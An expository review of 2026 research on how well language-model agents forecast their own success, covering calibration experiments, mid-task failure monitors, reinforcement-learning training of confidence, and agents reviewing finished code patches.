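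The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Nine contracts can be arranged in $2^9 = 512$ patterns of solvable and unsolvable tasks, and each model went through all 512. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that did not fit. This design gives every model the same 50% chance of success, but it leaves out the 676 tasks that only some models could solve, so a model could do well just by recognising tasks that are hard for everyone.

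Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its AUROC did not improve, so its profit rose only because it had started to act on its existing ability to tell the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. GPT-4.1 barely changed its forecasts or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, mostly because they accepted fewer. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so greater capability did not guarantee this improvement. No model fully corrected its overconfidence, and average forecasts stayed above 50% even after repeated failures.

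### Reasonable choices based on inflated forecasts

A model might earn little because its forecasts are wrong or because it makes poor choices given those forecasts. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time. Within each group, they looked for a forecast threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

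The thresholds also show how cautious a model is. At its threshold $p_w$, a model with $w$ dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If $u(w)$ is the value it places on having $w$ dollars, then

$$p_w\,u(w+1) + (1-p_w)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

which rearranges to

$$u(w) - u(w-1) = \frac{p_w}{1-p_w}\,\bigl[u(w+1) - u(w)\bigr]$$

With a threshold of 70%, for example, losing a dollar counts about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as much as gaining one. All the models were risk-averse in this sense.

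The researchers conclude that the choices were approximately rational given the forecasts, and that the inflated forecasts caused the poor results. The evidence that the choices were rational is somewhat weaker than it looks. The researchers report that each model's $u$ rises with wealth, as it should for a rational agent, but the second equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 1. The model also wrote its forecast and its decision on the same line, so the decision may have followed from the number it had just written. This explanation fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks a model's decision to answer more closely than it tracks whether the answer is correct.

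It still seems right that better forecasts would lead to better decisions, but the models' caution partly made up for their overconfidence. Sonnet 3.5 became profitable because its acceptance rate fell far more than its forecasts did. An engineer who recalibrates such a model's forecasts should also reset its acceptance threshold, or the model may decline too much.

### Forecasts during longer repairs

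The third experiment used 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which requires an agent to fix a reported problem in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test. After each call it stated the probability that it would eventually succeed, and it gave one more estimate after submitting its work. The tasks are too long to solve in hidden reasoning, so reasoning models could take part with their reasoning switched on. The earliest estimate comes after one tool call, so it is not quite a forecast made before starting.

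All ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, were overconfident. For most of them, the estimates didn't improve as the agent learned more about its task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), the AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first tool call.

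The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on tasks they would fail. Suppose an agent's confidence starts at 60% on both kinds of task. After ten calls it might be 85% on the tasks it will solve and 65% on the others. After fifty calls it might be about 90% on both, so it no longer helps to tell them apart. Several Sonnet models recovered some of the difference in confidence when they reflected on their submitted work.

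Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse. This suggests that the lack of reasoning in the other two experiments was not the main cause of the poor forecasts, although models trained since then may use reasoning differently.

### Training a model to decide before answering

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or delegate it to a stronger system, instead of giving a percentage chance of success. They first tested models with prompting alone, on 490 mathematics problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition questions. Every model, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more problems than it got right, and some chose to solve nearly all of them. Gemini 3.1 dates from early 2026, so newer models may choose better.

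They then trained six small open models to make this choice:

1. The model attempts each training problem five times. A mathematics problem counts as solvable if at least one attempt is right. A multiple-choice science question needs at least three right answers, because guessing is easier.
2. The model sees the problem again, writes a short analysis and chooses to solve or delegate.
3. Reinforcement learning gives a reward of +1 if the choice matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.
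4. After training, the researchers measure again which problems the model can solve, because the training may have changed this.

The Qwen3 models needed a warm-up first because they chose to solve almost every problem. Their sampled choices on a problem usually all earned the same reward, so training had no difference in reward to learn from. The researchers therefore began with problems on which a model sometimes chose one option and sometimes the other.

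They scored the choices with *macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two options. An option's F1 score combines how often the model was right when it chose that option with how often it chose that option when it should have. A model that can solve 82% of problems and attempts them all has a macro F1 of about 0.45.

| Model | Maths, before | Maths, after | Science, before | Science, after |
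|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

The models kept about 100% of their original accuracy. Models trained instead to imitate the bare labels kept on average only 34% of their accuracy in mathematics and 20% in science.

Imitating written explanations did less damage but produced worse choices. An agent can attempt the right number of tasks and still choose the wrong ones. One version of Qwen3-4B trained this way chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its choices were correct, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% were correct.

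For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, the trained choice did slightly better than checking whether five sampled answers agreed (a macro F1 of 0.80 compared with 0.78), and the model didn't have to answer first. The choice also saved calls to a stronger model. Qwen3-4B alone got 69% of the problems right, and a much larger Qwen3 model got 86%. When Qwen3-4B delegated 73 of the 490 problems to the larger model, the pair got 80% right, compared with 72% when the same number were delegated at random.

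A problem counts as solvable here if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts, which is a generous standard. A model with a 30% chance of solving a mathematics problem on each attempt has an 83% chance of meeting it, even though a single attempt would usually fail. An agent that gets only one attempt needs a stricter label. Yang and colleagues also tried stricter labels and scored the choices against single attempts, with broadly similar results.

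The mathematics training carried over only partly to 722 Python problems. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's macro F1 on them from 0.36 to 0.64, but the model still chose to solve 83% of the problems, when a single attempt succeeded on only 58%.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models had only learned which problems are hard in general. They measured how often each Qwen model and an unrelated model, OLMoE, solved each Python problem. Each Qwen model's choices still correlated with its own success rate after accounting for OLMoE's (0.22 to 0.32), and correlated much more weakly with OLMoE's success rate after accounting for its own (0.04 to 0.09). This is some evidence of knowledge specific to the model, but OLMoE is a small model from another family, and a better measure of general difficulty might explain more of the choices.

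These are single problems, whereas an agent has to forecast the result of a whole sequence of actions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older model, on simulated household tasks described in text. At every step the agent stated the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and its reward included a Brier term based on the final result. The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but the AUROC over the first three steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10. Each version of the reward had only one training run.

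The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. Every attempt at a task starts from the same observation, so a forecast made at the first step is mostly an estimate of how hard the task is for this agent.

### Using a record of past success

An engineer can sort past tasks by type and use the success rate for each type as the forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains such figures for the coding agents its researchers use. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in 25% when writing the code that runs models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

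Suppose an agent can accept or decline equal numbers of these two types of task as one-dollar contracts. Accepting everything earns an average of 4 cents per contract offered, accepting only the monitoring tasks earns 29 cents, and perfect foresight would earn 52 cents. Using each type's past success rate as the forecast gives an AUROC of 0.77, without asking the model for a prediction. GPT-5.2-Codex's own forecasts had an AUROC of 0.62 in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues, but this comparison favours the past success rates because they are very different for these two types. Within one type, this method gives every task the same forecast, so its AUROC is 0.5.

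A record also goes out of date. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, so an engineer still relying on the March record in October would have been far too cautious. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the rise may not reflect better agents. The record is also less reliable for tasks that people previously kept for themselves, because it covers only the tasks they chose to give to agents. Small samples make the rate uncertain too. Ten successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%, and a new type of task has no record at all.

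It might seem enough to put the record in the prompt and let the model adjust its own forecast. The nine-contract experiment suggests that this is unreliable, since GPT-4.1 had its failures in its context and barely reacted to them. It is safer for ordinary software to start from the record and use the model's forecast as additional evidence. If $r$ is the success rate for this type of task, the updated probability $p$ follows from

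$$\frac{p}{1-p} = k \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}$$

where $k$ is how many times more often the model gives this forecast on tasks of this type that succeed than on those that fail. An engineer can estimate $k$ from past tasks. Suppose an encouraging forecast has $k = 2$ and a discouraging one has $k = 1/2$:

| Kind of task | Record alone | Encouraging forecast | Discouraging forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 88% | 65% |
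| Any task of two to four hours | 46% | 63% | 30% |
| Code that runs models for users | 25% | 40% | 14% |

With a threshold of 50%, the model's forecast changes the decision only in the middle row. For the other two kinds of task, the record is enough to decide whether to start. If $k$ is close to 1 for every forecast the model gives, asking for one is pointless.

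## Updating the estimate during a long task

Partway through a task, an agent has evidence it lacked at the start, such as failed searches, error messages and test results. If it could tell from this evidence that it was failing, it could stop and save the remaining time and compute. However, stopping early also ends some attempts that would have succeeded, and monitoring itself uses time and compute.

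Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, work out when the savings are large enough. Suppose that running every task to the end costs $C$ in total and gives $N$ successes. Stopping early avoids a fraction $g$ of that cost, monitoring adds a fraction $m$, and the monitor wrongly stops a fraction $r$ of the successes. The cost per success changes from $C/N$ to

$$\frac{C\,(1-g+m)}{N\,(1-r)}$$

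which is an improvement only if $g > m + r$. For example, if 100 tasks cost a dollar each and half succeed, each success costs $2. A monitor that avoids 20% of the cost, adds 3% and stops 5% of the successes lowers this to about $1.75. If the monitor added 16% instead, the figure would rise to $2.02.

Cost per success is the right measure for someone with a fixed budget and plenty of similar tasks. If each task matters individually, a lost success counts at its full value. When a success is worth $k$ times its average cost, the monitor is worth having only if $g > m + kr$, which in the example means $k$ must be below 3.4.

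### Confidence during research tasks

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how early an agent's confidence starts to predict the outcome. They tested five open-weight models (which anyone can download), with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, ask for facts that take persistent web searching to find. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions from many fields. Each model attempted each question eight times, using a search engine and a tool for reading web pages, with at most 80 tool calls per attempt. Attempts at BrowseComp questions averaged 32 steps.

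At every step the model stated a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed four more signals from its token probabilities. They then tested how well each signal, taken at different points in the trajectory, predicted the final result. They excluded trajectories with fewer than 11 steps.

No signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point, and all were still below 0.70 when the task was 90% complete. The AUROC of stated confidence then jumped to 0.85 at the end. Using the lowest confidence stated so far instead of the latest raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

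The agents were also very overconfident. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and 65% by the end, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The ECE was 0.46 at halfway and 0.34 at the end. Both values equal the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents must have been overconfident at practically every level of confidence.

The 77% may exaggerate the problem, because the main prompt asked how likely the next step was to find useful information, and a search can do that even in an attempt that fails. Li and colleagues also tried two prompts that asked for the chance of a correct final answer. With Qwen3.5-122B on the two BrowseComp sets, confidence was still a weak predictor until near the end. The prompt's wording therefore does not seem to explain the poor ranking, but it might affect the size of the overconfidence.

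### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal largely to *path switching*, in which an agent gives up its current line of search and tries another. One BrowseComp question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, stating a confidence of 70% and then 65%. Its confidence fell to 60% when it searched for headmasters with Nobel-winning pupils, and to 55% when it combined the two clues. The combined search led it to Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and its confidence rose to 95%. A monitor that stopped the agent at its lowest confidence would have stopped it one step before it opened the right page.

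The researchers counted switches by searching the agents' text for 24 patterns, such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp trajectories, 70% of BrowseComp-zh trajectories and 37% of HLE trajectories. BrowseComp trajectories had 8.5 switches on average. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search found only 76% of the switches in a check against 200 hand-labelled trajectories, with almost no false alarms.

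In the five steps before an agent's last switch, the correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15. Five steps after the switch, it was between 0.3 and 0.5. Difficulty could explain this if hard questions cause both more switching and worse confidence estimates. The researchers therefore grouped GLM-4.7's BrowseComp attempts by how often the model solved the question:

| Successes in eight attempts | AUROC just before the last switch | AUROC five steps after it |
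|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 6 to 8 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

Confidence became more informative in every group, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the change. Timing might explain it, because five steps after the last switch the agent is closer to the end of the attempt and may already have found its answer. A monitor also can't wait for the last switch, because nobody can tell which switch was the last until the attempt is over.

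If switching is the cause, confidence should be more informative in tasks where it is harder to change direction. In TerminalBench 2.0, agents work at a command line, where each command can change files and so limit what the agent can do next. Only half of these trajectories contained a switch. For GLM-4.7 and two Qwen3.5 models, the halfway AUROC was 0.66 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.59 for the same models on the research tasks.

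This fits the explanation, but switching was even rarer on HLE, where confidence midway through a task was also a poor predictor. The AUROC figures leave out short trajectories, which probably had the fewest switches. In other work on coding agents, Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked on SWE-bench Verified, and Kaddour and colleagues found that agents' doubts midway through a task were uninformative.

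### Reflecting midway or retrying at the end

A developer can act on low confidence during an attempt or after it. In the research tasks, flagging every attempt with confidence below 80% at the halfway point caught 62% of the failures, and 68% of the flagged attempts went on to fail. Random flags would have been correct almost as often, because 62% of all attempts failed. At the end, the same threshold caught only 46% of the failures, but 95% of the flags were correct. Raising the threshold to 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flags were correct.

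Li and colleagues then compared two existing methods of acting on these signals. AUQ makes the agent reflect and make a new plan whenever its confidence drops below 80%. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish, then restarts the whole task if the final confidence is below 90%, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. It allows up to ten attempts. For a similar number of steps, BrowseConf-Neg was more accurate than AUQ with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Its accuracy also rose steadily with each additional attempt.

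This is good evidence for waiting until the end when the agent only reads web pages, since a failed attempt then wastes resources but does no other harm. However, the experiment only compares reflecting with retrying. AUQ never abandons an attempt, so the experiment doesn't test whether stopping a poor one halfway and starting again would use fewer resources.

A separate model may also notice more than the agent's own confidence reflects. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 look for patterns such as repeated failed searches in GLM-4.7's BrowseComp trajectories. At the halfway point, this method had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. But repeated failed searches may just mean that the question is hard.

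### Hard tasks and failing attempts

Starting again makes sense if only the current attempt is going badly. If the task itself is hard, a second attempt will probably fail too, and perhaps the agent should never have started the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual AUROC does not separate these two cases. In one example, an agent solves one programming task in nine attempts out of ten and another in one out of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, using no information from the attempts themselves. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

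In the benchmarks studied, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC are between attempts by different models or at different tasks. A within-task AUROC compares only attempts by the same model at the same task. In 67,074 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-480B at software tasks, a predictor that used the first two to twenty turns had an ordinary AUROC of about 0.67 but a within-task AUROC of about 0.50. For three older Llama 3 models, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

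Stronger models' failures seem harder to recognise. Among 17 models on another benchmark, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so ability may not explain the gap.

These results also cast doubt on reports of very early signals. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on a model's activations predict failure from the first round of interaction. With a target of letting 90% of successful attempts continue, checks based on these probes saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained similar probes on two other models and obtained an average within-task AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. Very early signals may therefore mostly reflect the difficulty of the task. They can still save computation, but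 a forecast made before the attempt starts might save more.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also warn against measuring progress as a percentage, because nobody knows how long an attempt will be until it ends. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.63 when tested after 25% of the trajectory, but 0.57 when tested at a fixed turn, although it had seen about the same amount by then. Li and colleagues' halfway results may therefore be slightly too optimistic.

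### Training confidence at every step

Agents might learn to recognise failing attempts if training rewarded them for it. RLCR does this for the confidence in a single answer, and Hathidara extends the idea to every step of a long task. Qwen2.5-7B makes six attempts at each training task. The final outcome $Y$ of an attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure, serves as the label for all its steps. In the simplest version, a confidence $c$ stated at any step earns

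$$r = 1 - (c-Y)^2 + 0.4\,c(1-c) + 0.2\,e$$

where $e$ is 1 if the model writes the confidence in the required format and 0 otherwise. Training compares this reward and the attempt's outcome with the averages for all six attempts, and makes the better responses more likely.

The squared term is the Brier score, which on its own makes it best to state the true probability of success $p$. The term $0.4\,c(1-c)$ keeps the model from stating only 0% or 100%, but it also moves the best answer. The average reward is highest when

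$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

so an agent with no chance of success does best to state 14%. This affects calibration but not the AUROC. It may partly explain why this version had an ECE of 0.115 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, while a version with a different term had 0.054.

Both figures are far below the untrained model's 0.42, but the agent achieved much of this improvement by learning that it usually fails. Failed attempts are longer than successful ones, so only 5.7% of the steps came from successful attempts. In the simplest version, average confidence fell from 48% to 16%.

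Hathidara also trained the model on recorded attempts in three environments and measured the AUROC over all steps. The last column of the table is for a formula that uses only the step number and the length of the model's output:

| Environment | Untrained confidence | Trained confidence | Step number and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
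| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The formula did better than trained confidence in two of the three environments. Step number helps predict the outcome because successful attempts tend to end early, so an agent still working after 25 steps will probably fail. But trained confidence also carried information that step number and length did not. After Hathidara controlled for both, trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while untrained confidence was close to chance.

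An AUROC over all steps can be high because confidence reflects the difficulty of the task, the position of the step, or an actual ability to predict how this attempt will end. Hathidara separates these explanations by changing which steps the AUROC compares. The results below are for the simplest version, trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld. The first three rows use only the first three steps of each attempt, and the last row uses all steps.

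| Steps compared | What can raise the AUROC | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success with any failure | Difficulty, position, foresight | 0.689 | 0.761 |
| Different tasks, using each task's average confidence | Difficulty | 0.825 | 0.862 |
| Attempts at the same task | Position, foresight | 0.606 | 0.585 |
| Same task and same step number | Foresight | 0.633 | 0.659 |

Only the change in the first row is clearly larger than the sampling noise. The comparisons within tasks are especially uncertain, because only 20 of the 128 tasks had both successes and failures. Across all the versions, the gain came mostly from ranking different tasks rather than attempts at the same task.

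TextWorld was a partial exception. Training raised the within-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps of an attempt, but not over the whole attempt. A control experiment couldn't show whether the confidence reward had caused this.

These results all come from small, older models playing text games. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar but statistically uncertain gain, and the live shopping agent succeeded too rarely for a useful test. Still, the larger study of coding agents also found that a task's difficulty is much easier to predict than whether a particular attempt will succeed.

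### When to abandon a chain of reasoning

The same decision arises within a single answer, when a model has written a long chain of reasoning that may not lead to a correct result. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) derive a rule for when to stop. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and stopping earns $r_\perp$, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the value of handing the problem to a person or a stronger model.

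Let $V$ be the expected reward for continuing. By the same reasoning as in Chow's rule, the model should stop if $V < r_\perp$ and continue if $V > r_\perp$.

However, $V$ depends on whether the model might stop later, which the rule is meant to determine. Davidov and colleagues avoid this circularity by using the value of always continuing to the end, which is the probability that the final answer will be right. With exact probabilities, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing, because the model stops only when stopping has a higher expected reward than finishing.

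The rule can do worse than waiting. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a handover is worth 0.5, the model has a 40% chance of being right, and the next paragraph it writes will show for certain whether its approach works. The rule stops now and scores 0.5. A model that writes the paragraph and hands over only if the approach fails scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. Davidov and colleagues call this gain the "option value of waiting". They prove that the rule does at least as well as a single check at a later point, but the proof assumes that a poor attempt can't recover before then. Research agents recover by switching paths, so the rule is less suitable for them.

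To estimate the probability of success, the researchers train a probe, using the correctness of each finished solution as the label for every token in it. They tested the rule on two small models from 2024 and competition problems from OlympiadBench. The table shows accuracy on the problems the models answered when they abstained on 90%:

| Model | Answering everything | Best check before starting | Best check after 100 tokens | Check at every token |
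|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The reasoning therefore contains useful information that the question does not. But abstaining loses most of Phi-3's right answers. Out of 100 problems, it gets about six right and four wrong and abstains on the rest, whereas it would get 16 right by answering them all. On GSM8K, a set of easier school problems, abstaining on 10% raised accuracy from about 88% to 92%.

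Checking at every token saves less computation than deciding before the start, because the model has to write something first. It saved 63% to 86% as much as deciding beforehand when the models abstained on 10% of problems, and 92% to 95% as much when they abstained on 90%. These tests compare different problems, so the probe may partly be using the reasoning to recognise hard problems rather than failing attempts.

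### When mid-task estimates are worth collecting

An engineer should first use what is known about each task's difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded coding attempts with a fixed budget of tokens. Choosing tasks by their token use and another model's success rate solved up to about 3.5 times as many tasks as taking them in turn. Adding a monitor that could stop an attempt after five turns gave no further gain. To help, the monitor would have needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a large budget or 0.93 with a smaller one, but monitors reach only 0.50 to 0.55 that early in an attempt.

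Later checks are more promising. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small monitor that reads the task and the agent's last eight steps, and raises no alarm during the first 20 steps. Its threshold was set to stop about 5% of the attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks that would have succeeded. The monitor saved 15% to 20% of the tokens across four models, while a simple step limit with the same target saved 10% to 12%. For Qwen3.6-27B, the formula at the start of this section gives a cost per solved task about 16% lower with the monitor and 7% lower with the step limit.

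Stopping midway can also increase the number of tasks solved if the next attempt can reuse earlier work. Wang and colleagues used a threshold that stopped about 25% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, then restarted Qwen3.6-27B and let it inspect, use or discard its earlier edits. The share of solved tasks rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, and token use rose by 44%. When the model restarted without the edits, it solved only 66.8%.

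The cost of the monitor can matter more than its accuracy. Liang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 monitor Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Opus had the highest AUROC in the study, 0.75, and its warnings avoided 16% of the agent's cost. But the monitoring cost 45% as much as running the agent, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%. Liang and colleagues' own monitor, which averages several small models trained on finished attempts, lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's cost per solved task by 4.5% and kept 99% of the agent's successes.

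The same threshold worked very differently on SWE-bench Pro, where attempts take longer. It lowered the cost per solved task by 24%, but it stopped 40 of the 144 attempts that would have succeeded. By the condition $g > m + kr$, using the threshold is a net loss if a solved task is worth more than about 1.6 times its average cost.

Developers who only want to measure an agent's success rate don't need every task finished, so they can also stop attempts that will probably succeed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes a monitor that stops an attempt once it assigns at least 90% probability to either success or failure. On one benchmark, it saved 20% of the steps and 84% of its early predictions were right. On another, it saved 16% of the steps and 90% were right.

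Recording the agent's stated confidence at each step adds little overhead, so an engineer can collect these estimates for a while without acting on them. Replaying the finished attempts with different thresholds then lets the engineer estimate $g$, $m$ and $r$ for the tasks the agent does. If a wrong action could do lasting damage, $g$ should include the damage that stopping would prevent, so even a fairly weak signal may be worth acting on. For research tasks that only read information, the evidence so far favours letting the agent finish and asking for its confidence at the end.

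## Having an agent judge its finished work

A search agent's confidence becomes informative once it has finished, but models do much worse at judging finished code. Kaddour and colleagues tested code review on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines in about four files. A second agent using the same model gave the confidence estimates, and it could not run any code.

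| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| The same, with a bug-hunting prompt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| The same, with a bug-hunting prompt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

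All three models were very overconfident at every stage in the table. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful ones were below 30%. The reviews of finished patches had Brier scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36. Using each model's overall success rate as the estimate for every task would have given much better scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may be better reviewers.

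The same problem appears on other benchmarks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five agent benchmarks it covers, with an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66 across three estimation methods.

Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after it, although the later reviewer had more information. The difference was not statistically significant for any model. Claude's AUROC, for example, had a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The earlier estimates did better for all three models, but the three results would point in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance alone. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from what makes the task hard.

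Estimates during the work followed a different pattern, falling as the agents progressed. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, GPT's average fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which was below its actual success rate. But the estimates fell for successful attempts as well as failed ones, and Claude's fell slightly more for the successes, by 46 points compared with 38. Only Gemini's AUROC improved, from 0.49 to 0.64, and that was based on just 22 successes. The same Claude model gave finished patches a 61% chance of success, compared with 17% for unfinished attempts, so its estimates seem to depend heavily on whether the work looks complete.

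### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The ordinary prompt asks the reviewer how likely the patch is to be correct. The bug-hunting prompt tells it to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate. In one task, a patch that failed had added a missing field to the list of fields that a library catalogue fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the response, and gave it 25%.

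This prompt lowered the average estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points and gave the best calibration of the three main methods for every model. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Each review cost 52 cents instead of 23, because the reviewer took nearly twice as many steps.

However, any prompt that makes an overconfident reviewer more pessimistic will improve its calibration. Suppose a reviewer gives every patch an 80% chance and 30% of them work. If a new prompt makes it say 65% every time, the ECE falls from 0.50 to 0.35 without the reviewer finding a single bug. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured how far the estimates fell for working and failing patches separately:

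| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failing patches | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt did nothing that Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates could not do better.

The prompt may have made Gemini's and Claude's estimates more informative. A larger drop in confidence for failing patches isn't enough to show this, because a prompt could spread the estimates out without changing their order, for instance by turning 90% into 85% and 80% into 65%. The AUROC rose for both models, but the intervals overlap widely, and Claude's rose only to 0.64, the same level as before it started work. If the effect on Claude is as large as it looks, about 300 tasks would probably be enough to confirm it.

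Calibration and ranking can also move in opposite directions when estimates are combined. Taking the lower of the estimates made before and after the work cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.32, with an AUROC of 0.57. Taking the higher one worsened the ECE to 0.44 but gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best of any method for GPT. With so few tasks, some combinations will look good by chance.

Asking several models is not a safe substitute for a better review either, because when the models agreed, it was mostly because they were all too optimistic. Before the work, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting prompt after the work, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

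### Preference for one's own work

A model might overrate its patches because they are its own. To test this, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review their own and each other's patches for 25 tasks. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%.

Both reviewers therefore preferred GPT's patches. These may have been better, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. Both reviewers were also overconfident about the other model's patches, so a preference for their own work can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

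Models may still favour their own work. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent choosing between its own draft and a colleague's could therefore discard the better one, even if its estimates for single pieces of work were well calibrated.

### Why search agents seem to do better

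The patch reviewers' AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58 is far below the 0.85 that Li and colleagues measured for the final confidence of search agents. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, because the intervals for the GPT and Claude reviews end at 0.70 and 0.67. But the two studies differ in several ways:

| | Search agents | Patch reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a hard question | Change several files in a project |
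| Who gives the estimate | The agent that did the work | A new agent on the same model |
| What it can see | Its searches and the pages it read | The task, the patch and the changed code |
| Models | Five open-weight models | Three closed models |

The difference between searching and coding probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Li and colleagues also had three models rate their own attempts at TerminalBench's command-line tasks, and the final AUROCs were 0.79, 0.85 and 0.87. However, SWE-bench Pro has different coding tasks, and different models attempted them.

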